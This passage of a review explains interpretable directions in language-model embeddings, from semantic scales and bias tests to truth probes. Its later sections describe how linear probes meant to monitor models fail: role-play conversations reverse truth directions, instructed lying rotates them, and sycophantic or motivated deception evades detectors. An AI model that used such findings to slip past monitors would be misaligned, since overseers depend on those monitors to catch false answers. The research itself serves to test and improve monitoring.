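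Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each feature the probability that a similar one would appear in a separately trained dictionary. Across several models, layers and dictionary types, the stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the vectors and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features contributed little individually, and most responded to rare spellings or word forms. The instability is therefore less damaging than the 30% and 42% suggest, because those figures weight all features equally, regardless of how much each contributes.

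Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data with known features to see how the instability arises. When a feature occupied several dimensions, dictionaries trained from different seeds found the same subspace but divided it into different directions. A plane, for example, has no preferred pair of axes if the data in it look much the same from every angle. The learned directions inside such a subspace are as arbitrary as the axes of word2vec, so researchers have to describe the whole subspace if they want a result to hold after retraining.

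## How can a scale such as good to bad be built from contextual vectors?

With ICA and sparse autoencoders, researchers find directions first and name them afterwards. A researcher who already has a property in mind, such as how good or how dangerous something is, can instead build a direction from words that mark the property's two ends. Similarly, on Osgood's scales from the 1950s, people marked a word's place between two opposites. Many papers call a direction built this way a "semantic axis", but it need not line up with a coordinate axis, so "scale" is less confusing.

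### The recipe for static vectors

SemAxis, a method Jisun An and colleagues published in 2018, builds a scale by subtracting the average vector of the words at one pole from the average at the other. Suppose *good* is (5, 2), *excellent* is (3, 4), *bad* is (1, −2) and *awful* is (1, 0). The averages are (4, 3) and (1, −1), so the difference is d = (3, 4), which has length 5. SemAxis scores a word by the cosine between its vector w and d, but this example uses the word's value along d, which is w · d / |d|. If *holiday* is (2, 3) and *accident* is (3, −1), they score 3.6 and 1.

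Both scores are positive, but *accident* is still nearer the bad end. The two pole averages score 4.8 and −0.2, so the midpoint is 2.3. Zero is neutral only if the vectors have been shifted so that the midpoint is at zero.

Gabriel Grand and colleagues (2022) built scales for properties such as size and danger. For danger, they contrasted *safe*, *harmless* and *calm* with *dangerous*, *deadly* and *threatening*. They averaged the differences between all pairs of opposites, which gives the same direction as subtracting the average vector of one set from that of the other. People had rated animals, sports, cities and other items on the same properties. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, measured how often such scales put two words in the same order as the ratings. With GloVe vectors the average was 64%, where guessing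 gives 50%. Single scales ranged from 87% for the gender of first names to 46% for the speed of sports. Any two sets of words define a direction, even if the vectors don't encode the property.

Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, replaced all of an embedding's axes with 1,468 scales, each built from the difference between the vectors of two opposites. To score a word, POLAR looks for weights with which these difference vectors add up to the word's vector, rather than projecting the word onto each scale separately. The weights are the scores, so a word's score on one scale depends on which other scales are on the list. Suppose the vector for *accident* is (3, −1), and the list contains the good–bad difference (3, 4) and one other, (1, 0). Then *accident* is −0.25 × (3, 4) + 3.75 × (1, 0), and its good–bad score is −0.25. If the other difference is (0, 1) instead,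 *accident* is 1 × (3, 4) − 5 × (0, 1), and its good–bad score is 1.

Classifiers did about as well with POLAR's scores as with the original vectors, but this isn't evidence that the scales are meaningful. When there are more scales than axes, one can normally compute the original vector from the scores, even if the scales come from 1,468 random word pairs. A test with people is more informative. For each of 100 words, three annotators saw POLAR's five strongest scales mixed with five weak ones and chose the five that suited the word best. Their top choice was one of POLAR's five for 88% of the words, compared with 50% by chance. The test checked whether the scales were relevant to a word, but not whether POLAR placed the word nearer the correct pole.

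### What changes with contextual vectors

In BERT, *good* and *bad* have a different vector in every sentence, so the scale depends on which sentences are sampled. Suppose that in a second sample the average for the bad pole is (−1, 3) instead of (1, −1), while the good pole stays at (4, 3). The scale, which is the good pole minus the bad pole, changes from (3, 4) to (5, 0). Suppose also that *sick* is (1, 3) in *a sick child* and (4, 0) in *a sick guitar solo*. On the first scale the child's *sick* scores 3 and the solo's 2.4, so the child's is rated slightly more positive. On the second scale they score 1 and 4. The scores for *sick* vary between its uses on either scale, and even the order of those uses can change with the seed sentences.

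Opposites also tend to fit the same sentences. *The food was ___* could end in *good* or *bad*, so BERT's training does little to separate the two words' vectors in that context. Averaging over many such sentences produces poles that are close together, and small differences in which sentences are sampled can then greatly change the scale's direction.

### Defining the poles by word sense

The word *right* means "correct" when paired with *wrong* but refers to a direction when paired with *left*. Engler, Sikdar and colleagues (2023) therefore built each pole in *SensePOLAR* from one sense of a word. They took 1,763 pairs of opposite senses from WordNet that had example sentences for both words, ran the sentences through BERT-base, and averaged the vectors for each sense. The remaining steps are the same as in POLAR, except that they also subtracted an average word vector.

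*Milk* and *coal* get neutral scores on a scale between *black* and *white* as ethnicities, but lie far apart on the scale for the colours. A single black–white scale would mix the two properties.

Engler and colleagues repeated the annotation test with 15 words in short contexts. The annotators' top choice was among SensePOLAR's five strongest scales 88% of the time, and both of their top two choices were among them 56% of the time, compared with 50% and 22% by chance. With only 15 words, a single word can shift these percentages by almost 7 points. In another test, annotators saw only a word's ten strongest scales and its scores on them, and had to decide which of two senses the word had. They chose correctly about 95% of the time, though the researchers had picked the examples by hand.

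The method depends on WordNet's example sentences. Engler and colleagues found that one good example is usually enough, but that rare senses and poor examples give poor scales. A pole built from a single sentence also reflects whatever else that sentence is about.

### Choosing sentences that bring out the contrast

In *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022) looked for sentences that fit one opposite better than the other. They started with 723 scales, whose poles are groups of similar adjectives from WordNet. For each adjective they collected up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, blanked out the adjective, and had BERT-base predict the missing word. They discarded sentences in which the opposites were more probable than the synonyms and kept the 100 in which the synonyms were most probable. For *bad*, a sentence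 like *The food was ___* would rank low because *good* fits too, but it would be useful if it continued with a complaint to the manager.

They also tried standardizing the vectors, which keeps outlier dimensions from dominating the cosine. To test a scale, they left out one adjective, rebuilt the scale from the others, and took the cosine between the left-out adjective and the rebuilt scale, reversing the sign for one pole. A positive average for a pole means its left-out adjectives fall on their own side on average, and a scale is consistent if neither pole's average is negative. Three annotators separately ranked the five methods by how well their strongest scales described 11 groups of occupations, with 1 as the best rank.

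| Vectors | Seed sentences | Average cosine | Consistent scales | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | none | 0.101 | 503 | 3.49 |
| BERT | random | 0.084 | 393 | 3.58 |
| BERT | selected | 0.101 | 436 | 3.33 |
| BERT, standardized | random | 0.111 | 468 | 2.64 |
| BERT, standardized | selected | 0.133 | 512 | 1.97 |

Without standardizing or sentence selection, BERT's scales were less consistent than GloVe's. Standardizing helped more than selecting sentences, and using both worked best. The consistency test favours selection somewhat, because choosing sentences that suit an adjective's synonyms makes the contexts within a pole, including those of the left-out adjective, more alike. The annotators' ranking doesn't have this bias. Even the best method failed on 211 of the 723 scales. BERT did particularly poorly on directions such as east and west, and on *lower-class* and *upper-class*.

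### Adjusting a scale with human ratings

Erk and Apidianaki used people's ratings to correct a scale. If y_i is the rating of word i and w_i its vector, they look for a direction f that minimises

Σ (w_i · f − c y_i − b)²,

where c and b are constants that training also adjusts. This fails by itself. Most categories have about 50 rated words, and with 300 axes or more there are many directions that fit 50 ratings perfectly. The researchers also got perfect fits after shuffling the ratings among the words. They therefore added a penalty for moving away from the seed-based direction and included the seed words with extreme invented ratings.

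The researchers fitted each scale to four fifths of the words and tested it on the rest. For BERT and RoBERTa they averaged each word's vectors over many sentences, so every word had a single score.

| Vectors | Correct order, seeds only | Ratings only | Seeds and ratings | Squared error, seeds and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 64% | 54% | 80% | 0.7 |
| BERT-large | 64% | 51% | 71% | 2.0 |
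| RoBERTa-large | 57% | 51% | 69% | 1.9 |

The gains are probably smaller than they look. The measure mostly compares a held-out word with words the scale was fitted to. If the fit puts those words in the right order, a method that placed every held-out word in the middle would get 75% of these comparisons right, because it would go wrong only on words between the middle and the held-out word's true place. Erk and Apidianaki checked that the measure agrees with ordinary rank correlation, but they used seed-based scales, which aren't fitted to ratings.

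The squared errors show the same pattern. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1, so guessing the average rating for every word would give an error of about 1. Of the two models, only GloVe has adjusted scales with a lower error than that. Ratings therefore seem to improve GloVe's scales, but we won't know whether they improve BERT's until someone compares held-out words only with each other. However, on formality and complexity, where seed-based scales already worked fairly well, adding ratings made GloVe's scales slightly worse.

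### Bias as a worked case

The word embedding association test, which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017, measures whether, say, male names are closer to career words and female names to family words. For a name w, career words a and family words b, it computes

s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b).

If all vectors have length 1, this score equals the dot product of w with the difference between the two pole averages, so the test builds a scale from family to career. The effect size is the average score of the male names minus that of the female names, divided by the standard deviation of all the names' scores. It runs from −2 to 2, and by convention 0.8 is large. If two male names score 0.3 and 0.1 and two female names score −0.1 and −0.3, the averages differ by 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.22 and the effect size is 1.79.

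A static embedding gives one effect size. With 20 words in two sentences each, a contextual model gives more than a million, one for each combination. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, collected sentences from Reddit comments and drew 10,000 combinations at random, with one occurrence of every word in each. They summarized the effect sizes ES_i with a weighted average,

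Σ v_i ES_i / Σ v_i, where v_i = 1 / (V_i + σ²).

V_i is the variance of the scores within combination i, and σ² is the variance of the effect sizes between combinations. A combination with noisier scores therefore gets less weight.

The effect sizes varied most in GPT-2, followed by GPT, BERT and ELMo. The significance tests give a rough estimate of the spread. In a smaller run with 1,000 combinations, GPT-2 had an average effect of 0.05 (p = 0.06) on a test comparing the names of African American women and European American men. That implies a standard error of about 0.03, and multiplying it by the square root of 1,000 gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 to 1 for single combinations. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a third or more of the combinations would show a large effect in one direction or the other, even though the average is close to zero. A study that used only one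 set of sentences for this test could therefore find a large effect in either direction, or almost none, in GPT-2.

The average is more stable, but its p-value can be misleading. Drawing more combinations shrinks the standard error, so almost any average becomes significant if enough are drawn. Five results were significant with 10,000 combinations but not with 1,000. The p-value also doesn't account for the uncertainty from choosing these particular names and attributes.

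The average still depends on where the sentences come from. BERT's effect for gender and career was 0.92 with newly drawn sentences and 0.41 with one fixed set that Guo and Caliskan used for all four models. Husse and Spitz repeated this test in *Mind Your Bias* (2022) with Reddit comments and with bare template sentences, such as "This is" followed by the word. They also added two newer next-token models, OPT and BLOOM.

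| Model | Template sentences | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 1.41 | 1.43 |
| BERT | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| OPT | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| BLOOM | −0.02 | 0.00 |

OPT's gender bias looks large in templates but small in Reddit comments. Coding errors can also change the measured bias. An earlier study reported −0.10 for ELMo with templates, and Husse and Spitz traced the difference from their own result to a coding error that retrieved character vectors instead of word vectors.

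Guo and Caliskan conclude that more contextual models are less biased overall. However, the effect size is the average gap between the groups divided by the standard deviation, which increases when vectors vary more between contexts. The effect size would therefore fall in more contextual models even if the gap stayed the same. In the example with four names, doubling the standard deviation to 0.45 cuts the effect size from 1.79 to 0.89, while the gap remains 0.4. Guo and Caliskan also took GPT-2's vectors from its last layer, where a few outlier dimensions dominate the cosine similarity. Reporting the gap and the standard deviation separately, using standardized vectors, would show whether the association is weaker.

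### Comparing two uses of one word

Variation in a word's score across contexts complicates a bias score, but it also shows how the word's uses differ. Lucy and colleagues studied posts from online communities hostile to women. They replaced words for women with *person* or *people*, so that only the context could affect the score, and placed each occurrence on a scale from *lovable* to *detestable*. *People* scored 0.244, toward *detestable*, in a phrase about "those evil people", and −0.156, toward *lovable*, in a sentence about two little people who are "absolutely amazing". These examples are among the most extreme, but a static embedding would give *people* the same score in both.

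The word itself still strongly influences where its contextual vector falls on a scale. When Lucy and colleagues replaced the names of occupations with *person* in Wikipedia articles, much the same scales scored highest for every group of occupations, so they had to measure how far each group's scores moved from the usual ones for *person*. For mathematics and statistics, the scores moved toward *calculable*, which makes sense, but for agriculture the largest shift was toward *boneless*.

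A score also doesn't show how the word is related to the pole. Health occupations lie close to *unhealthy* because doctors work with sick people. Engler and colleagues found *doctor* far toward *guilty* on a scale from *innocent* to *guilty*, perhaps because stories about guilty doctors are more interesting. If an occurrence of *women* scores close to *unpleasant*, the writer may find women unpleasant, or may be describing something unpleasant that happened to them.

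## Does a direction found in one context keep its meaning in another?

The scales in the previous section assume the linear representation hypothesis, as do many probes and methods for controlling models. Under this hypothesis, a model represents a concept such as truth or danger as one direction in its vector space. If so, researchers could find the direction once, on convenient examples, and reuse it. They could monitor a model by taking the dot product of its vectors with the direction, or steer its output by adding a multiple of the direction to its vectors.

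Reusing a direction in a new context requires claim 4, that the direction indicates the same property in every context. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priors in Time* that, under the hypothesis, if one can change each concept separately, the concepts should also vary independently in text. In BERT, most trends along an axis were specific to one dataset. In newer models, a direction can fail to keep its meaning within a single conversation.

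### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a Google chat model. They collected yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and balanced them so that "yes" and "no" were right equally often. They gave the model each question with both answers and recorded the residual stream at the answer token. They then trained a logistic regression, a type of linear probe, to separate right answers from wrong ones.

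Let φ(q, a) be the probe's score for answer a to question q. The margin is

margin = Σ (φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)),

where a_i⁺ is the right answer to question i and a_i⁻ the wrong one. If the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, it adds −3. A change that moves both scores by the same amount cancels out.

In the simplest test, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The scripted replies follow this instruction, and one states that the Earth is about a million times larger than the Sun. The margin on held-out questions shrank after the instruction and became negative after these example replies. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way. Both directions also reversed in another model, Qwen3 14B, though less cleanly.

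This "factuality" direction may never have tracked truth. Ordinary training rewards true answers, so the true answer is usually also the expected one, and a probe can't separate the two without examples where they differ. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new direction to data that included opposite-day versions of the questions, with the true answers still labelled as true.

They then tested the new direction on two longer conversations. In one, from earlier research, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. On general questions the margin stayed roughly the same throughout. On questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", it became negative in both. (Qualia are subjective experiences, and the researchers counted "no" as the factual answer.) Gemma's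 own answers changed in much the same way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The drop to 63.3% suggests that the damage extends beyond the topic itself. Whether the model is a language model and whether chakras have power are separate questions, but a character who claims to be a god is relevant to both.

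The researchers chose the probe's layer partly by how well the probe handled general facts in the same conversations they were testing, which made them more likely to find that those facts stay in place. However, the order of the results was the same at every layer they could read. The reversal appeared as soon as factuality became readable, about a third of the way through the model. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little.

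### Roles, stories and steering

The researchers inserted Gemma's replies in both conversations rather than having Gemma write them. When they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the result was similar. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was taking.

After the chakras conversation, the researchers added a message announcing an evaluation and a reply in which the model criticises its earlier claims. This reversed much, but not all, of the change in the margin on chakras. Unexpectedly, the margin on general-fact questions shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

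Stories changed the margins far less than the conversations did. The margins hardly changed when the user had asked for a story and the model had supplied one about a civilization inside the Sun. They changed more with a story about a language model becoming conscious. With only two stories, this is modest evidence that the effect depends on whether the model has apparently made the claims in its own voice.

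To steer Gemma, the researchers needed a direction at the token before the answer, so they fitted another one, which predicts whether the right answer is "yes". With no conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more inclined to answer "yes" to questions about chakras, but after the chakras conversation it made Gemma less inclined to. After the consciousness conversation, adding it still made Gemma more inclined to answer "yes" to questions about consciousness, so checking that a direction works in one long conversation doesn't guarantee that it will work in another. The experiment also doesn't establish whether Gemma uses the factuality direction itself, which the researchers could read only after the answer.

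### Has the direction changed, or the statement?

A negative margin could mean that the direction has changed meaning, so high scores no longer indicate truth. It could also mean that the direction has kept its meaning but the model represents the statement differently, for instance as true within the role it is playing.

The general questions are strong evidence against a wholesale change in the direction's meaning. If high scores had come to indicate falsehood after the chakras conversation, the scores for the question about sound in a vacuum would have reversed too. The scripted argument also fits a change in how the model represents the statement better, since it would be odd for a direction to change meaning with every message. Lampinen and colleagues favour this explanation and attribute the reversals to role-play.

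That leaves open what the constant meaning is. "True according to the current speaker" would fit, because even a speaker who claims to be a god can accept ordinary physics. But column E in the first section's table showed how easy it is to rescue claim 4 by renaming the property afterwards. If we specify in advance that the property is truth about the world, claim 4 fails under either explanation, and a monitor would mark false answers about chakras as true.

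Another possible meaning of the truth direction is "true given the text so far". In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models with 7 and 13 billion parameters statements preceded by premises, such as "the children are wet" after "four children are playing in some water". Premises generally changed the statement's score on the truth direction. Shifting the premise's vector along that direction also changed the statement's score, which suggests that the models use the direction when they draw inferences. However, unrelated premises often changed the score too, which this meaning doesn't explain.

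Role-play by itself can leave truth scores nearly unchanged. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin in 1882. They scored false statements the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and other false statements the character would have rejected. When the prompt described the character, the model identified itself as that character every time. Yet the truth scores of both kinds of statement fell, though they fell less for the falsehoods the character would have believed (by 0.91) than for the others (by 1.88).

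Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues read the model's own answers. This can't fully explain why the results differ, because Sturgeon and colleagues got much the same results with the statements in the model's turn. A likelier reason is that Gemma's conversations had already asserted the claims the researchers later tested, whereas the historical characters had only a description or, in another version, up to 32 questions and answers about their lives.

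Retraining a model can change the direction itself. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, makes a model harmful in general. The truth directions fitted before and after this training had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the scores of falsehoods that deny atrocities or endorse their perpetrators rose by 0.28, even when the direction was refitted after training. Training a model on a historical character's answers raised the scores of falsehoods the character would have believed by only 0.05.

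### Rotation from layer to layer

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied where in the network this kind of change happens. They had Llama 3.1 8B judge factual statements under either an honest prompt or one of 156 prompts telling it to lie. At each layer, they computed a factuality direction for each condition by subtracting the average vector of the false statements from that of the true ones. The two directions were nearly parallel in the earliest layers and began to diverge around layer 9 of 32.

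If c_i is the cosine between the two directions at layer i, the rotation score is the largest drop from any layer in the first half to any layer in the second:

r = max (c_i − c_j).

The researchers also computed r for three other tasks. In the sycophancy task, they prompt the model to agree with a user who is wrong. In the spatial task, the model has to identify whether an object is on the left or right from the viewpoint of a person sitting opposite. The hallucination task compares questions the model usually gets right with ones it usually gets wrong, and the researchers meant it as a control in which no direction should turn.

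| Task | Prompts | Average r | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Spatial perspective | 20 | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The p-values come from shuffling the true and false labels and recomputing r. Yang and colleagues report rotation for sycophancy but not for hallucination, yet their own test suggests the opposite. Shuffled labels usually produce a drop as large as the one for sycophancy, but almost never one as large as the one for hallucination. There is good evidence of rotation for lying and for the spatial task, and the spatial result suggests that rotation isn't specific to truth.

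A rotation alone doesn't show that the direction has changed its meaning. If true statements average 1 and false ones −1 on some line, and lying swaps them, the direction from false to true has turned by 180 degrees. One can equally say that the line kept its meaning and the statements changed sides. The average rotation for lying is smaller. If the directions start out parallel, a drop of 1.447 in their cosine leaves it at about −0.45, an angle of 117 degrees. The difference between true and false statements along the old direction is then reversed and makes up only 20% of the total squared difference. The other 80% is at right angles to that direction. Lying therefore seems both to swap the statements on the old line and to move most of the difference between them onto other directions.

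The researchers looked for a cause by copying the outputs of a few middle-layer attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. This reproduced most of the change in the answers and also rotated the direction. They conclude that the rotation and the lie have a common cause, which is a weaker claim than that one produces the other.

For instructed lying, a monitor might avoid the problem by reading an early layer, before the directions separate. That wouldn't have helped in Gemma's conversations, where the margin was already reversed in the earliest readable layers.

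### Do relations between concepts persist?

Even if single directions change, concepts might keep the same arrangement relative to each other. Hu, Niu and Varma examined this in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), using 23 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, none trained for chat. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral template, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five others that direct attention to aspects such as a word's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. A word's displacement is its vector in one of those five templates minus its vector in the neutral one.

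Hu and colleagues report that no single direction dominates the displacements, since the first principal component explains only 7 to 15% of their variance. But principal component analysis subtracts the average first, so this figure excludes any shift all the words share. In another of their measures, which includes that shift, the displacements typically lie 38 to 50 degrees from a common direction, while unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart. The shared shift therefore accounts for roughly half of a typical displacement's squared length, and the rest depends on the word. The displacements of concrete words vary less in direction than those of abstract words, and words with many close neighbours in word2vec move less.

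Different models have similar patterns of similarity between words. The researchers made a table of similarities between all pairs of words in each model and compared the tables with a measure that ignores rotation and scale. For most pairs of models, the score stayed above 0.7 at nearly all depths (1 is a perfect match). Models also move words in similar ways. The researchers predicted how a held-out word moves in Llama by averaging the displacements of other words in Llama, giving more weight to words that move like the held-out word in Qwen. These predictions were clearly more accurate than predictions made with shuffled weights.

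Hu and colleagues infer that concepts are stable because the relations between them stay consistent as context moves them. Their comparisons support only the narrower conclusion that different models arrange and move concepts alike in the same context. To show that relations persist across contexts, they would have to compare one model's similarity table across templates. Gemma is a counterexample to the broadest version of the claim. After the chakras conversation, right answers about chakras scored below wrong ones, while right answers about general facts still scored above wrong ones, so the relation between the two sets of answers had changed.

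### Methods that treat each token alone

Most tools for finding directions ignore the order of the text. A sparse autoencoder, for example, adds up its penalty token by token. Lubana and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming

P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) P(z₂) … P(z_T),

where z_t lists the strengths of all the features at token t. Under this assumption, the features active at one token give no information about those at the next, and the typical number of active features is the same at the start of a text as at the end.

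Lubana and colleagues found that real vectors occupy more dimensions later in a text and that the vectors of the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of a vector's variance. Any 500 vectors would account for some of that variance, because they span a large space. If an autoencoder may use only a few features where the data vary in many dimensions, it has to describe neighbouring vectors with different sets of features, and the features no longer show how close the vectors are.

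Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, first predicts as much of each vector as it can from the earlier ones, then describes the remainder with sparse features. This separates slowly changing context from what the current token adds. In the chakras conversation, it might show that the context has changed, but it wouldn't by itself show what a high factuality score means in the new context, because a feature's meaning can change whether or not the method models time.

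### Testing a fixed probe for monitoring

If a monitor raises an alarm whenever a fixed probe gives an answer a low truth score, the probe's high accuracy on held-out examples of the kind used in training is little evidence that the monitor will work elsewhere. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports an extreme case in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper measures AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" scored almost 1 on new statements of that form but about 0 on negated ones, which means it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones.

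Refitting the probe in each context would hide this failure, because the new probe would learn the reversed sign. The test has to use the same probe, with the same sign and alarm threshold, in every context. The threshold needs a separate check, because neither AUROC nor Lampinen and colleagues' margin changes when all scores shift by the same amount. In the consciousness conversation, the scores for right and wrong answers both drifted toward "not factual", which could trigger false alarms even where the probe ranks the answers correctly.

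The test questions also have to cover the conversation's topic. After the chakras conversation, Gemma got every question about chakras wrong, but a check based on general facts would have shown few problems.

Training data should match the prompts used in practice. Poulis and colleagues found that adding "Is the following correct?" before simple facts made the probe's direction almost perpendicular to the one fitted without the question, and that probes trained without it failed in some layers when it was present. Task difficulty also matters. A probe trained on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a country scored 0.57 on five-city lists, while one trained on five-city lists scored 0.82.

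A probe that detects some kinds of falsehood can miss others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained a separate probe on each of five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked on the other four kinds, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, in which Llama 3.3 70B dropped its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophancy, did well on every one. So a probe can fail to transfer even when a shared direction exists, if its training data didn't pick that direction out.

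Broad training data is therefore worthwhile, but a direction's good score on the kinds of dishonesty in its training data doesn't show that it will work on new ones. Lampinen and colleagues refitted a direction on data that included opposite day, and it still failed on chakras. A fairer test holds out whole kinds of context from training, such as all role-play, rather than a random tenth of the questions.

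Comparing directions by cosine is not a substitute for such tests. The directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine of −0.92, but if the data have a variance of 100 on axis 1 and 0.01 on axis 2, both rank almost everything by axis 1. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

This measure gives 0.995 for these two directions. Across pairs of datasets, it explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

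A probe also needs retesting whenever the model changes. Probes trained on facts, definitions, logic and fiction detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B but only 0.62 in the chat version. Nor does a good monitoring direction have to be good for steering. In a smaller Llama, most directions specific to one kind of truth made right answers to factual questions slightly more likely relative to wrong ones, while the shared direction made them slightly less likely. (The questions were all factual, which favours directions fitted to facts.)

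Another option is to monitor the path a vector takes through the layers. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on such paths to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie. It was right 90% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, but only 77% with system prompts it hadn't seen. When they applied it to role-plays in which the model had a motive to deceive, such as selling a car, rather than instructions to lie, accuracy fell to 68%.
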